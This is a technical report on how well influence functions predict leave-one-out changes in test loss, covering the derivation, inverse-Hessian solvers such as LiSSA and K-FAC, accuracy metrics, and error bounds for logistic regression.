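# How accurately influence functions predict leave-one-out changes in test loss: logistic regression, support vector machines and convolutional networks

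## Leave-one-out loss change and the influence estimate

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a model's loss, a measure of its error, on a test example would change if one example were removed from the training data and the model were trained again. The formula needs only the existing model, so it avoids retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the idea from statistics and used it to trace predictions back to training data, find mislabelled examples and debug models. They also compared the predicted changes in loss with the true changes after retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and correlated well for a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network common in image recognition. Later studies of neural networks found larger discrepancies, which Zhu and Cangelosi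 (2025), in their review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, attribute to the shape of the loss, random initialization and the way optimizers move through the parameters.

### The leave-one-out effect

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to fit n examples z₁, …, zₙ. In image classification each example pairs an image with its label. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the example z. The training loss is the average over the data:

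R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Training searches for the minimizer θ̂, the parameters at which R is smallest. Now take one training example z out of the data and train again. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of z on a test example t is the resulting change in the loss on t:

LOO effect = L(t, parameters trained without z) − L(t, θ̂)

A positive value means the test loss rises when z is removed, so z was helpful for t. A negative value means that z was harmful.

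The definition varies between papers in how it treats weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters that many training procedures add. Koh and Liang include any such penalty in L, so removing an example also removes its 1/n share of the penalty. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, keep the penalty as a separate term that removing an example leaves unchanged. To first order, this choice shifts the predicted effects of all training examples on a given test example by the same amount, so it does not change their order.

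Measuring the LOO effect of every training example takes n retrainings. Koh and Liang call this prohibitively slow, and their logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 55,000 training images. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that one retraining per training example is infeasible for large language models. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a small network on a million examples and computed how one of its predictions responds to the label of each example, a quantity closely related to influence that takes the same amount of computation. After a setup of under five minutes, they computed all million values in under 0.2 seconds on one graphics card, whereas retraining would have required a million refits.

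### Origins in statistics

The jackknife, a statistical method, omits each observation in turn, recomputes an estimate such as a mean or a variance, and uses the spread of the results to judge how reliable the estimate is. Jaeckel (1972), in the Bell Laboratories memorandum *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proposed slightly reducing the observation's weight instead of omitting it, then taking the limit as the reduction goes to zero, which gives the derivative of the estimate with respect to that weight. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the same derivative to describe how robust an estimator is to small changes in the data.

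Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, showed that the effect of deleting any one data point from a linear regression can be calculated exactly from the fit to the full data, without running n + 1 regressions. A point can fit badly but have little influence on the fit. In one of his examples, employment figures for 1947 to 1962, removing 1951 changed the fit most, although 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an Empirical Influence Function for Detecting Influential Cases in Regression*, developed such diagnostics further to help analysts find influential cases and decide whether they belonged in the analysis.

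Koh and Liang point out that researchers in this literature worked with small datasets (24 observations and 10 parameters in Cook and Weisberg's case), so they could concentrate on exact solutions or on describing the error. Koh and Liang's own logistic regression had 7,840 parameters.

### Deriving the estimate

The derivation treats removal as the far end of a continuous change. Give the example z some extra weight ε in the training loss, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize the sum

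R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary training loss, so θ(0) = θ̂. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's term (1/n) L(z, θ) in R, leaving only the other n − 1 examples. (Their sum is still multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/(n − 1), but a constant factor does not change where the minimum is.) So θ(−1/n) is exactly the result of retraining without z. As ε goes from 0 to −1/n, θ(ε) traces a curve from the original model to the retrained one. The influence estimate follows the tangent to that curve at ε = 0.

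Finding the tangent takes two kinds of derivative. The gradient ∇L lists the slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, and it describes the curvature of the training loss, meaning how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. At a minimum every slope is zero, which gives the optimality condition for θ(ε):

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

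Both gradients here sit at the unknown point θ(ε). A first-order Taylor expansion rewrites them in terms of the known point θ̂. With Δ = θ(ε) − θ̂ for the change in parameters, it reads

[∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

where ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on z alone. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero, because θ̂ minimizes R. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −ε [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

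For a very small ε, the second term in the brackets alters Δ only by something of the order of ε². The derivation drops it:

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the tangent. Jaeckel's memorandum already has it for a single parameter, as the slope for one observation divided by the average curvature over all of them. Removal means ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in the parameters is therefore

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

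The last step carries this change over to the test example. By the chain rule, a small move Δ changes the loss on t by the gradient of that loss multiplied by Δ. The result is the influence estimate:

influence estimate = (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The superscript T turns the first gradient from a column into a row, so that the product is a single number.

The gradient on z is large when the model predicts z badly, which is why outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have much influence. The inverse Hessian enlarges the effect in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, because the other examples do little to constrain the parameters there. Koh and Liang tested the effect of removing these factors in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for classifying a test 7 and every training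 1 appeared harmful. The full formula identifies many harmful 7s. The version without the inverse Hessian misses them because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is at least zero and the label alone determines the sign of the estimate.

### Sign and scale conventions

In this report, "influence estimate" means the predicted change in test loss from removing z, including the factor 1/n. A positive estimate, like a positive LOO effect, indicates that z is helpful.

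Papers differ on the sign and scale of influence. Koh and Liang define it as the derivative with respect to ε, the extra weight on z, so their formula has a minus sign and no 1/n. They multiply it by −1/n before comparing it with retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi keep that definition, under which a positive value means the example is harmful. In *RelatIF* (2020), a paper on choosing training examples that explain a prediction, a positive value means the example is helpful. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) subtracts ε L(z, θ) from the training loss where Koh and Liang add it, which reverses the sign. Sindlinger and colleagues also drop the minus sign, and say so in a footnote. These differences don't change the mathematics, but a reader who overlooks them can mistake a correlation of 0.9 for −0.9, or think a prediction is n times too large.

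### Assumptions

The derivation requires three conditions. The parameters θ̂ must be a true minimum of the training loss, so that ∇R(θ̂) is zero and drops out of the expansion. The loss must be twice differentiable, because the expansion uses its Hessian. The training loss must also be strictly convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that training can settle only at a single minimum.

Koh and Liang state the third condition together with a positive definite Hessian, which means that the training objective curves upward in every direction. The formula needs this property to invert H. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee it. For example, the function θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative at the minimum is zero. Strong convexity does guarantee it, because it requires the curvature to stay above some positive number everywhere. A weight-decay penalty on all the parameters of a logistic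 regression makes the objective strongly convex.

Both the true LOO effect and the influence estimate depend on the loss having a unique minimum. If the loss has several minima, two retrainings without z can end at different parameters, so the LOO effect depends on how the retraining starts and proceeds. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate the assumptions, because their loss surfaces are often flat or curve downward in some directions and developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. Support vector machines, classifiers that penalize examples on the wrong side of a margin, violate a different assumption, because their usual loss has a kink where no derivative exists.

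Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate is the tangent to a curve. The conditions guarantee that the tangent exists and has the right slope at ε = 0, but they do not determine how far the curve bends away from it by ε = −1/n.

### The mean of four numbers

The smallest useful example has a single parameter, θ. The training points are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error, L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)². The mean minimizes the training loss, so θ̂ = 4. Each loss has second derivative 1, so H = 1, and every assumption behind the influence estimate holds.

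The loss on the 10 has slope 4 − 10 = −6 at θ̂, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the parameter by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of the remaining values, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

For a test value of 5, the error is larger. The slope of the test loss at θ̂ is 4 − 5 = −1, so the influence estimate is (−1) × (−1.5) = +1.5. The test loss actually rises from ½(5 − 4)² = 0.5 to ½(5 − 2)² = 4.5, a LOO effect of +4. The estimate has the right sign but is well under half the right size.

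Two approximations produce the gap. The first is dropping a term from the brackets in the derivation. The formula divides by the curvature from all four numbers, which is 1, but removing the 10 leaves only ¾ of that curvature. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the true step of −2. Statisticians write this correction in terms of the removed point's leverage. With the corrected step, the predicted loss change becomes (−1) × (−2) = +2. The second approximation is the chain rule, which treats the test loss as a straight line. The test loss is a parabola with curvature 1, so a step of length 2 adds ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. The total is 4, which is exact because squared error, unlike most other losses, has no nonzero derivatives beyond the second.

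Geertsema and Geertsema explain the first error another way. They show that, for losses of this kind, deleting a point has the same first-order effect as replacing its target value with the model's own prediction. Here that means replacing the 10 with a 4. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so the change is −1.5, which matches the formula. But the 4 is still in the data, and it keeps the mean closer to 4 than deleting the 10 would.

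Jaeckel reached the same result differently. He wrote the effect of reducing a point's weight as a series, and the influence estimate is only the first term. For the four numbers, the running total is −1.5, then −1.875, then about −1.97, and it approaches −2.

The influence estimate is more accurate with more data. If we remove a 10 from 100 numbers with mean 4, the predicted parameter change is −6/100 = −0.0600 and the true change is −6/99 = −0.0606. For a test value of 5, the influence estimate is +0.060 and the LOO effect is +0.0624. The estimate is about 4 percent too small, compared with more than 60 percent for four numbers, and most of the remaining error comes from the curvature of the test loss. The improvement is partly due to the simplicity of a mean, where every number contributes equally to the curvature of the training loss. In a model with many parameters, one unusual example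 can contribute most of that curvature in its own direction, however large the dataset.

### Two correlations and what they leave out

Researchers usually measure accuracy by removing many training examples one at a time, pairing each predicted change in loss with the actual one, and computing the correlation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of changes divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and intercept. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed after replacing each value with its rank within its own set. It reaches 1 when both sets put the examples in the same order.

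The four numbers show how much this can conceal. Removing each of them in turn, with the test value still 5, gives these changes in test loss:

| Number removed | Influence estimate | LOO effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.99. But the method misses the one large effect by 2.5 and overstates the effect of removing the 1 by half. Multiplying every estimate by ten would not change either correlation.

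Geertsema and Geertsema make this complaint about the standard measures in the field, and propose to report R², the coefficient of determination, without any rescaling of the predictions. It equals 1 minus the mean squared gap between predicted and actual changes, divided by the variance of the actual changes. They apply it to changes in training labels, but the arithmetic carries over to removals. They also split it into parts:

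R² = 2ρα − α² − β²

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes, α is the standard deviation of the predicted changes divided by that of the actual ones, and β is the predicted mean minus the actual mean, divided by the actual standard deviation. A perfect prediction has ρ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0. For the four numbers, ρ is 0.99, α is 0.46 and β is −0.36, which gives an R² of 0.57. The predictions correlate closely with the actual changes, but they vary less than half as much and are too low on average.

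An error of scale matters to someone who wants to know how much the test loss would change, but not to someone who needs only the order of suspicious training examples to check by hand. Some methods give up scale deliberately. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, normalize the gradients so that a few very large ones cannot dominate, and their scores no longer predict the size of any change in loss. Pearson and Spearman correlations can also disagree. A few large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, while Spearman correlation gives the order of many tiny effects as much weight as the order of the large ones, which later became a point of dispute in work on neural networks. A scatter plot of predicted against actual changes, which Koh and Liang drew for their main comparisons, does show an error of scale, because the points stray from the diagonal.

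## Computing the estimate for models with many parameters

The influence estimate contains the inverse of the Hessian, which is infeasible to compute for most neural networks. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. Forming it takes on the order of np² operations, because each of the n training examples contributes its own p-by-p matrix to the average. Inverting it takes on the order of p³ more. For Koh and Liang's logistic regression, with 7,840 parameters, forming the Hessian takes about 3.4 trillion operations and inverting it takes about 0.5 trillion, which one computer can manage. The Hessian of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network with about 25.5 million parameters, would have 650 trillion entries and fill about 2.6 petabytes at 32-bit precision.

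### Hessian-vector products

The formula only needs the product of the inverse Hessian with a gradient. Several methods can find that product as long as they can multiply H itself by a vector v, which is cheap. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, so for a small number δ

Hv ≈ [∇R(θ̂ + δv) − ∇R(θ̂)] / δ

Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute this product exactly, without choosing a δ, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. This typically takes on the order of p operations per example, or np for the whole training set, and requires storing only vectors of length p.

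The order of multiplication saves even more. Since H is symmetric, one can first solve for a vector s that depends only on the test example:

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(t, θ̂)

influence estimate = (1/n) sᵀ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each test example needs its own s, but the same s works for every training example. With 55,000 training images, one solve and 55,000 dot products replace 55,000 solves. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that the dot products also take computation, because a search for the most influential examples requires the gradient of every training example. But in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) report that solving for s was the most computationally demanding step. On MNIST, their whole calculation took about 30 times as long for ResNet-50 as for a small convolutional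 network.

### Conjugate gradients

When H is positive definite, H⁻¹v minimizes the function ½xᵀHx − vᵀx, because the gradient Hx − v is zero only at x = H⁻¹v. The conjugate gradient method searches for this minimum starting from x = 0. Each iteration multiplies H by the current search direction, moves x to the lowest point along that direction, and recomputes the remaining error v − Hx. It then combines this error with the direction just used to get a new direction, chosen so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress.

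In exact arithmetic the method reaches the answer after at most p iterations, and in practice far fewer often give a good approximation. Koh and Liang used it for their main comparisons with retraining. It has drawbacks for neural networks, because each iteration uses all n training examples and the method works poorly when H is estimated from small random samples. It also requires a positive definite H, because a surface that curves downward in some direction has no lowest point.

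### The stochastic recursion

For large datasets, Koh and Liang used a faster method that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan had developed for optimization. Its name is LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. It is based on the geometric series

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

which holds for any number a between 0 and 2. The same series gives the inverse of a matrix if all its eigenvalues lie in that range. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are its curvatures along p perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. To compute H⁻¹v, the procedure is:

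1. Start with x₀ = v.
2. Draw a training example at random and multiply the Hessian of its loss, H̃, by the current x.
3. Set xⱼ = v + xⱼ₋₁ − H̃xⱼ₋₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x settles. The number of updates is the depth.
5. Run the whole procedure several times and average the results. The number of runs is the number of repeats.

Each H̃ equals H on average, so the expected result approaches H⁻¹v as the depth grows. With r repeats of depth J, computing the influence of all n examples takes on the order of np + rJp operations.

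A single direction with v = 1 shows why the settings matter. If the curvature is 0.5, the recursion gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and soon gets close to the correct answer, 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but the first 100 terms add up to only 63, and it takes about 500 terms to reach 99. If the curvature is 3, the recursion gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverges. Multiplying the Hessian by a factor small enough to bring the largest curvature below 1 prevents divergence, and the result can be corrected for the factor at the end. But this also shrinks the small curvatures, so the flat directions need even more steps.

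Koh and Liang tuned the scaling by trial when they had no bound on the curvature. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, showed how to calculate it. They treat the recursion as stochastic gradient descent on the bowl-shaped function above, with the scaling factor as the step size, and derive all the settings from the largest eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues. Both can be estimated from Hessian-vector products. They also proved that, even with a correct scaling factor, the recursion may fail to converge if each step samples too few examples, although every sample is right on average. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they recommend at least 100 images per step. With 10 images per step, the results converged more slowly, even when averaged over ten runs.

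Their error bound consists of a convergence error, which shrinks with more steps, and a sampling error, which depends on the number of examples per step and remains however long the recursion runs. Averaging repeated runs reduces the sampling error but not the convergence error. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, reduced sampling error by choosing more representative examples. In a test that removed a whole class of images, 900 chosen examples did as well as 1,300 random ones.

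### Damping

Damping replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix, which adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue. The inverse Hessian multiplies the part of a gradient along each eigenvector by 1 divided by the curvature there. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their convolutional network, the multipliers change as follows:

| Curvature | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping |
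|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0 | undefined | 100 |
| −0.005 | −200 | 200 |
| −0.02 | −50 | −100 |

Damping barely changes the multiplier where the curvature is high, halves it where the curvature equals λ, and makes it finite where the curvature is zero. It also turns slightly negative curvature positive. In the last row, λ is too small to do this, so the curvature stays negative and the multiplier doubles. Klochkov and Liu note that the negative eigenvalues of real networks are not always small, so a modest λ may not make the matrix positive definite.

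Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of ½λ‖θ − θ̂‖² for moving away from the trained parameters, so the estimate approximates the effect of retraining with that penalty rather than ordinary leave-one-out retraining. Weight decay is part of the training loss, so it affects the retrained model too.

The solver needs fewer steps when λ is larger. For ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu recommend about 150 steps with λ = 5, but their rule would require more than 50,000 with λ = 0.01. Wang and colleagues show that stopping the recursion early, after J steps with scaling factor α, is roughly equivalent to increasing the damping λ by 1/(αJ), which mostly affects the flat directions.

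### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Another way to remove negative curvature is to leave out the part of the Hessian that produces it. Suppose a model has one parameter and one output f(θ), and the loss is ½(f(θ) − y)² for a target y. The second derivative of the loss is

f′(θ)² + (f(θ) − y) f″(θ)

The first term is a square, so it is never negative, but the second can have either sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix G generalizes the first term to many parameters and outputs. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI is positive definite for any positive λ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes substituting G for the Hessian as standard practice.

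For logistic regression, G and H are identical, apart from any weight-decay term, because the outputs before the final conversion to probabilities are linear in the parameters. In a neural network, they are close when the model fits its training data well, because f(θ) − y is then near zero. The discarded term can be large early in training. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cautions that this term may contain curvature information that matters for influence, even if optimization works well without it.

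### Kronecker-factored approximations

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. It first sets the entries of G that link different layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that block still has about a million rows and a million columns.

The second simplification uses the fact that the gradient for each weight is the product of the activation entering the layer and the slope of the loss at the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that these two are statistically independent. The block then becomes the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the activations and one for the slopes, each with about a thousand rows. (A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other.) Inverting the two small matrices and taking the Kronecker product of the results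 gives the inverse of the block.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the gradients, so any errors in the eigenvectors remain. Convolutional layers require further assumptions, and Wang and colleagues found that EK-FAC performs worse on networks that contain them.

K-FAC and EK-FAC reuse one factorization for every test example, whereas the stochastic recursion must be rerun for each one. But more computation does not bring them closer to the true inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed gradients from GPT-2-style language models and left out the eigenvalue correction because it did not clearly improve their results.

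### How much error the solver adds

An influence estimate can disagree with retraining because the solver computed H⁻¹v inaccurately, or because the formula would be wrong even with an exact inverse. One can check the solver without retraining by multiplying its answer by H and comparing the result with v. The answer can still be inaccurate when the difference is small, because in a direction with curvature 0.01, an error of 1 in the answer changes the result by only 0.01.

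The solver added little error on a convex model. Koh and Liang ran the stochastic recursion on their MNIST logistic regression with 10 repeats of 5,000 iterations, drawing 50,000 examples in total, fewer than the training set contains. The predictions still matched retraining closely. A single repeat gave noisier results but still identified the most influential examples. They judged both runs from scatter plots and gave no correlations. This model was a favourable case because its weight decay of 0.01 kept the curvature well above zero in every direction.

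Basu and colleagues made the same comparison on small neural networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could invert the exact Hessian. The stochastic method gave only marginally lower Spearman correlations with retraining, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. They conclude that stochastic estimation is "erroneous, especially when the network is deep", but a marginal difference on Iris doesn't support so strong a claim. Correlations also fell with depth when they used the exact Hessian, so the stochastic method was not the main cause of the decline in these networks.

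Two studies from 2025 found larger effects, but both tested predictions about training on random halves of the data, not about removing single examples. They scored predictions by the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual results across many such halves, averaged over training runs. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and compared five versions of the curvature matrix, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. The exact Hessian generally scored best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its layer-by-layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for under 4 percent of the matrix error between the Hessian and K-FAC but about 72 percent of the loss in score. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for about 5 percent of the loss in score, as expected if the Hessian term that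 the Gauss-Newton matrix omits shrinks as the model fits its data.

Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, runs the stochastic recursion but multiplies each update by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, so that flat directions converge almost as fast as steep ones. It usually converged in under 200 iterations, whereas the plain recursion can take thousands. On ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. The 0.6 comes from averaging estimates over several trained models, so the better solver may not explain the whole gain. But scores also rose within a single calculation as the flat directions converged, which is more direct evidence that the solver helped. Wang and colleagues argue that poor solutions have made influence functions look less reliable than they are.

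Better solvers do not remove the effect of depth. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks scored lower with every version of the matrix, including the exact Hessian. Basu and colleagues used only the stochastic method for their larger networks, so those correlations include an unknown amount of solver error. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* later measured solver error separately.

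## Error bounds for logistic regression and other convex models

For convex models with a unique minimum, it is possible to prove bounds on the error that remains in the influence estimate even with an exact inverse Hessian. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) splits this error into two parts. The first is the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step, a more accurate estimate. This gap has a simple formula in logistic regression. The second is the gap between the Newton step and true retraining, which is usually much smaller but harder to bound.

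### One Newton step

Newton's method minimizes a function by repeatedly forming a quadratic approximation to it and moving to the minimum of that quadratic. A single such step from θ̂, taken on the loss of the remaining examples, approximates retraining without an example z.

The algebra is simpler with a sum of losses than with an average. Write S = nH for the Hessian of the summed training loss, including any weight-decay penalty, and suppose that removing an example leaves the penalty unchanged. Write g for the gradient of the loss on z and C for its Hessian, which is the curvature that z itself supplies. All the gradients sum to zero at θ̂, so without z they sum to −g. The two estimates of the change in the parameters are

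influence estimate: Δ ≈ S⁻¹g

Newton step: Δ ≈ (S − C)⁻¹g

The Newton step and the influence estimate differ only in C, the term that the derivation of the influence estimate drops. When the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression, the Newton step is exact. In the example of the mean of four numbers, the Newton step gives the true change of −2, while the influence estimate gives −1.5.

*Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) showed how to measure the effect of single observations on a logistic regression from quantities that an ordinary fit already produces. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) credits Pregibon with observing that one Newton step is remarkably accurate for this purpose. SAS, a standard statistical package, still uses the one-step estimate for its logistic regression deletion diagnostics (*The LOGISTIC Procedure*).

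### Leverage and the 1/(1 − h) correction

A logistic regression gives an example with features x the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)) of having the label y = 1. The gradient of its loss is g = (p − y)x, and its curvature is C = p(1 − p)xxᵀ. This matrix curves only in the direction x, so the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of S − C without a new matrix inversion:

(S − C)⁻¹ = S⁻¹ + p(1 − p) S⁻¹xxᵀS⁻¹ / (1 − h)

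where h = p(1 − p) xᵀS⁻¹x

Multiplying both sides by x turns the last term into S⁻¹x multiplied by h/(1 − h). Adding the first term, S⁻¹x, gives S⁻¹x/(1 − h). Since g is a multiple of x,

Newton step = S⁻¹g / (1 − h)

The number h is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, so the influence estimate points in the same direction as the Newton step but is shorter.

If p = 0.9 and xᵀS⁻¹x = 2, then h = 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18 and 1/(1 − 0.18) = 1.22, so the correction raises the influence estimate by 22 percent. If p were 0.5 with the same xᵀS⁻¹x, h would be 0.5 and the correction would double the estimate. Because h does not depend on the label, the correction at p = 0.9 is 22 percent whether the example is labelled 0 or 1, even though its gradient is nine times as long when the label is 0.

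Without weight decay, the leverages of all n examples add up to d, the number of parameters, so the average leverage is d/n. Weight decay lowers the total, which statisticians call the effective degrees of freedom. One of Koh and colleagues' datasets has 20,000 hospital records with 127 features, so its average leverage is at most about 0.006. Another, the Enron spam detection dataset, has 4,137 emails with 3,289 features, so its average leverage can be as high as about 0.8.

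Individual leverages can be far above the average. For example, an email in the Enron collection might contain 20 words that occur once each and in no other email. Apart from this email, only the penalty adds curvature for those words' weights, and Koh and colleagues' penalty adds about 4.1 in the summed loss. If the model is undecided about the email (p = 0.5), the 20 words contribute 0.25 × 20 = 5. The correction factor is then at least 1 + 5/4.1, or about 2.2, so the influence estimate is less than half the Newton step.

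The correction carries over to the predicted change in test loss, because multiplying the step by some factor multiplies its product with the test gradient by the same factor. It does not fix the error from the chain rule. A convex test loss curves upward, so the actual change is always higher than the straight-line approximation predicts. Removing a helpful example therefore raises the loss more than predicted, and removing a harmful one lowers it less. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this error by computing the test loss directly at the parameters that the Newton step reaches.

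Rubinstein and Hopkins call each example's Newton step its rescaled influence function. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they add up its members' steps, each computed as if only that example were removed. In logistic regression this only requires dividing each example's influence estimate by its own 1 − h, and they found the resulting sum much closer to the effect of retraining than the uncorrected estimate. The sum avoids the new inverse that a full Newton step requires for every group, and it lets an analyst find the group with the largest predicted effect by sorting the individual effects.

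### Guarantees that assume curvature everywhere

In logistic regression the Newton step is not exact, because p(1 − p) changes as the parameters move. The older guarantees limit the resulting error with four quantities: the number k of removed examples; the length G of the longest gradient among them; a limit M on how much the Hessian of the remaining loss can change per unit of distance; and the smallest curvature m of the remaining loss at any point in parameter space. The assumption that m is positive is strong convexity. The proof has three steps:

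1. The gradient of the remaining loss at θ̂ has length at most kG, so the Newton step has length at most kG/m.
2. If the Hessian stayed constant, the gradient at the end of the step would be zero. Since the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance, the gradient there has length at most ½M(kG/m)².
3. With curvature of at least m everywhere, the minimum lies no farther away than this length divided by m.

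Together they give

Newton step error ≤ Mk²G² / (2m³)

Koh and colleagues proved a bound of this form. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives explicit error bounds for the influence estimate itself. *Approximate Cross-validation* (Wilson, Kasy and Mackey, 2020) proves that the influence estimate and the Newton step give nearly the same result when they replace retraining in leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each example in turn and measures the loss on it.

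The bound divides by the cube of the minimum curvature m, so it is large when m is small. The curvature of logistic loss, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at θᵀx = 0, about 0.007 at θᵀx = 5, and about 0.00005 at θᵀx = 10, so it has no positive minimum over the whole parameter space. Weight decay makes the minimum positive, but usually still small. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the influence estimate was more accurate in their experiments than their theory predicted.

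Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculated how loose these bounds are. The weight decay that gives the best test loss is roughly proportional to d/n. At that weight decay, the older bound scales as k²n/d², so it grows with the dataset while the true error shrinks. Some earlier theorems require strong convexity only near the retrained parameters, or on the path to them. But those parameters are unknown before retraining, so an analyst who wants a guarantee in advance needs strong convexity over the whole parameter space.

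### Conditions near the Newton step

Rubinstein and Hopkins replaced these assumptions with conditions around the end of the Newton step, a point that anyone can compute from the trained model. In simplified form, there are three:

- Within a distance r of that point, the remaining loss has curvature of at least m.
- Anywhere along the step, the change in the Hessian since θ̂, multiplied by the step, has length at most c.
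- The ratio c/m is smaller than r.

The remaining loss then has a local minimum within c/m of the end of the Newton step. If the loss is convex, that minimum is the retrained model.

The proof resembles the older one. The second condition ensures that the gradient at the end of the step has length at most c. Moving a distance s outward from there raises the outward slope by at least ms, so the loss can only rise beyond s = c/m. The lowest point within distance r must therefore lie within distance c/m.

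Here m is the smallest curvature in a small region, where p(1 − p) cannot shrink much. The second condition is also milder than a limit on the whole Hessian, because it concerns only the direction of the step. A larger r makes the third condition easier to satisfy, but requires the curvature to stay high over a larger region.

### Error rates for Gaussian data

To turn the theorem into numbers, Rubinstein and Hopkins applied it to a deliberately simple model. Each of the n examples has d features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The best parameters for the population have a length that does not grow with n or d, and both k and d are much smaller than √n. The labels need not follow a logistic model, and the proofs use no weight decay. The distances between the estimates, measured in parameter space, scale as follows:

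| Distance | k random examples | Worst choice of k examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² |

The upper and lower bounds match up to constants and powers of log n, so no analysis could improve these rates for this model by more than those factors.

When a single example is removed (k = 1), the Newton step's error is about d/n², and the influence estimate differs from the Newton step by about d^1.5/n². This difference is √d times the Newton step's error, so when d is large it accounts for nearly all of the influence estimate's error.

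How serious that is depends on the size of the change being predicted. A vector of d standard normal features has a length of about √d, and p − y is typically of constant size, so the gradient has a length of about √d. The summed Hessian has curvature proportional to n. Removing one example therefore moves the parameters by about √d/n. Dividing the errors by this distance gives

relative error of the influence estimate ≈ (d^1.5/n²) / (√d/n) = d/n

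relative error of the Newton step ≈ (d/n²) / (√d/n) = √d/n

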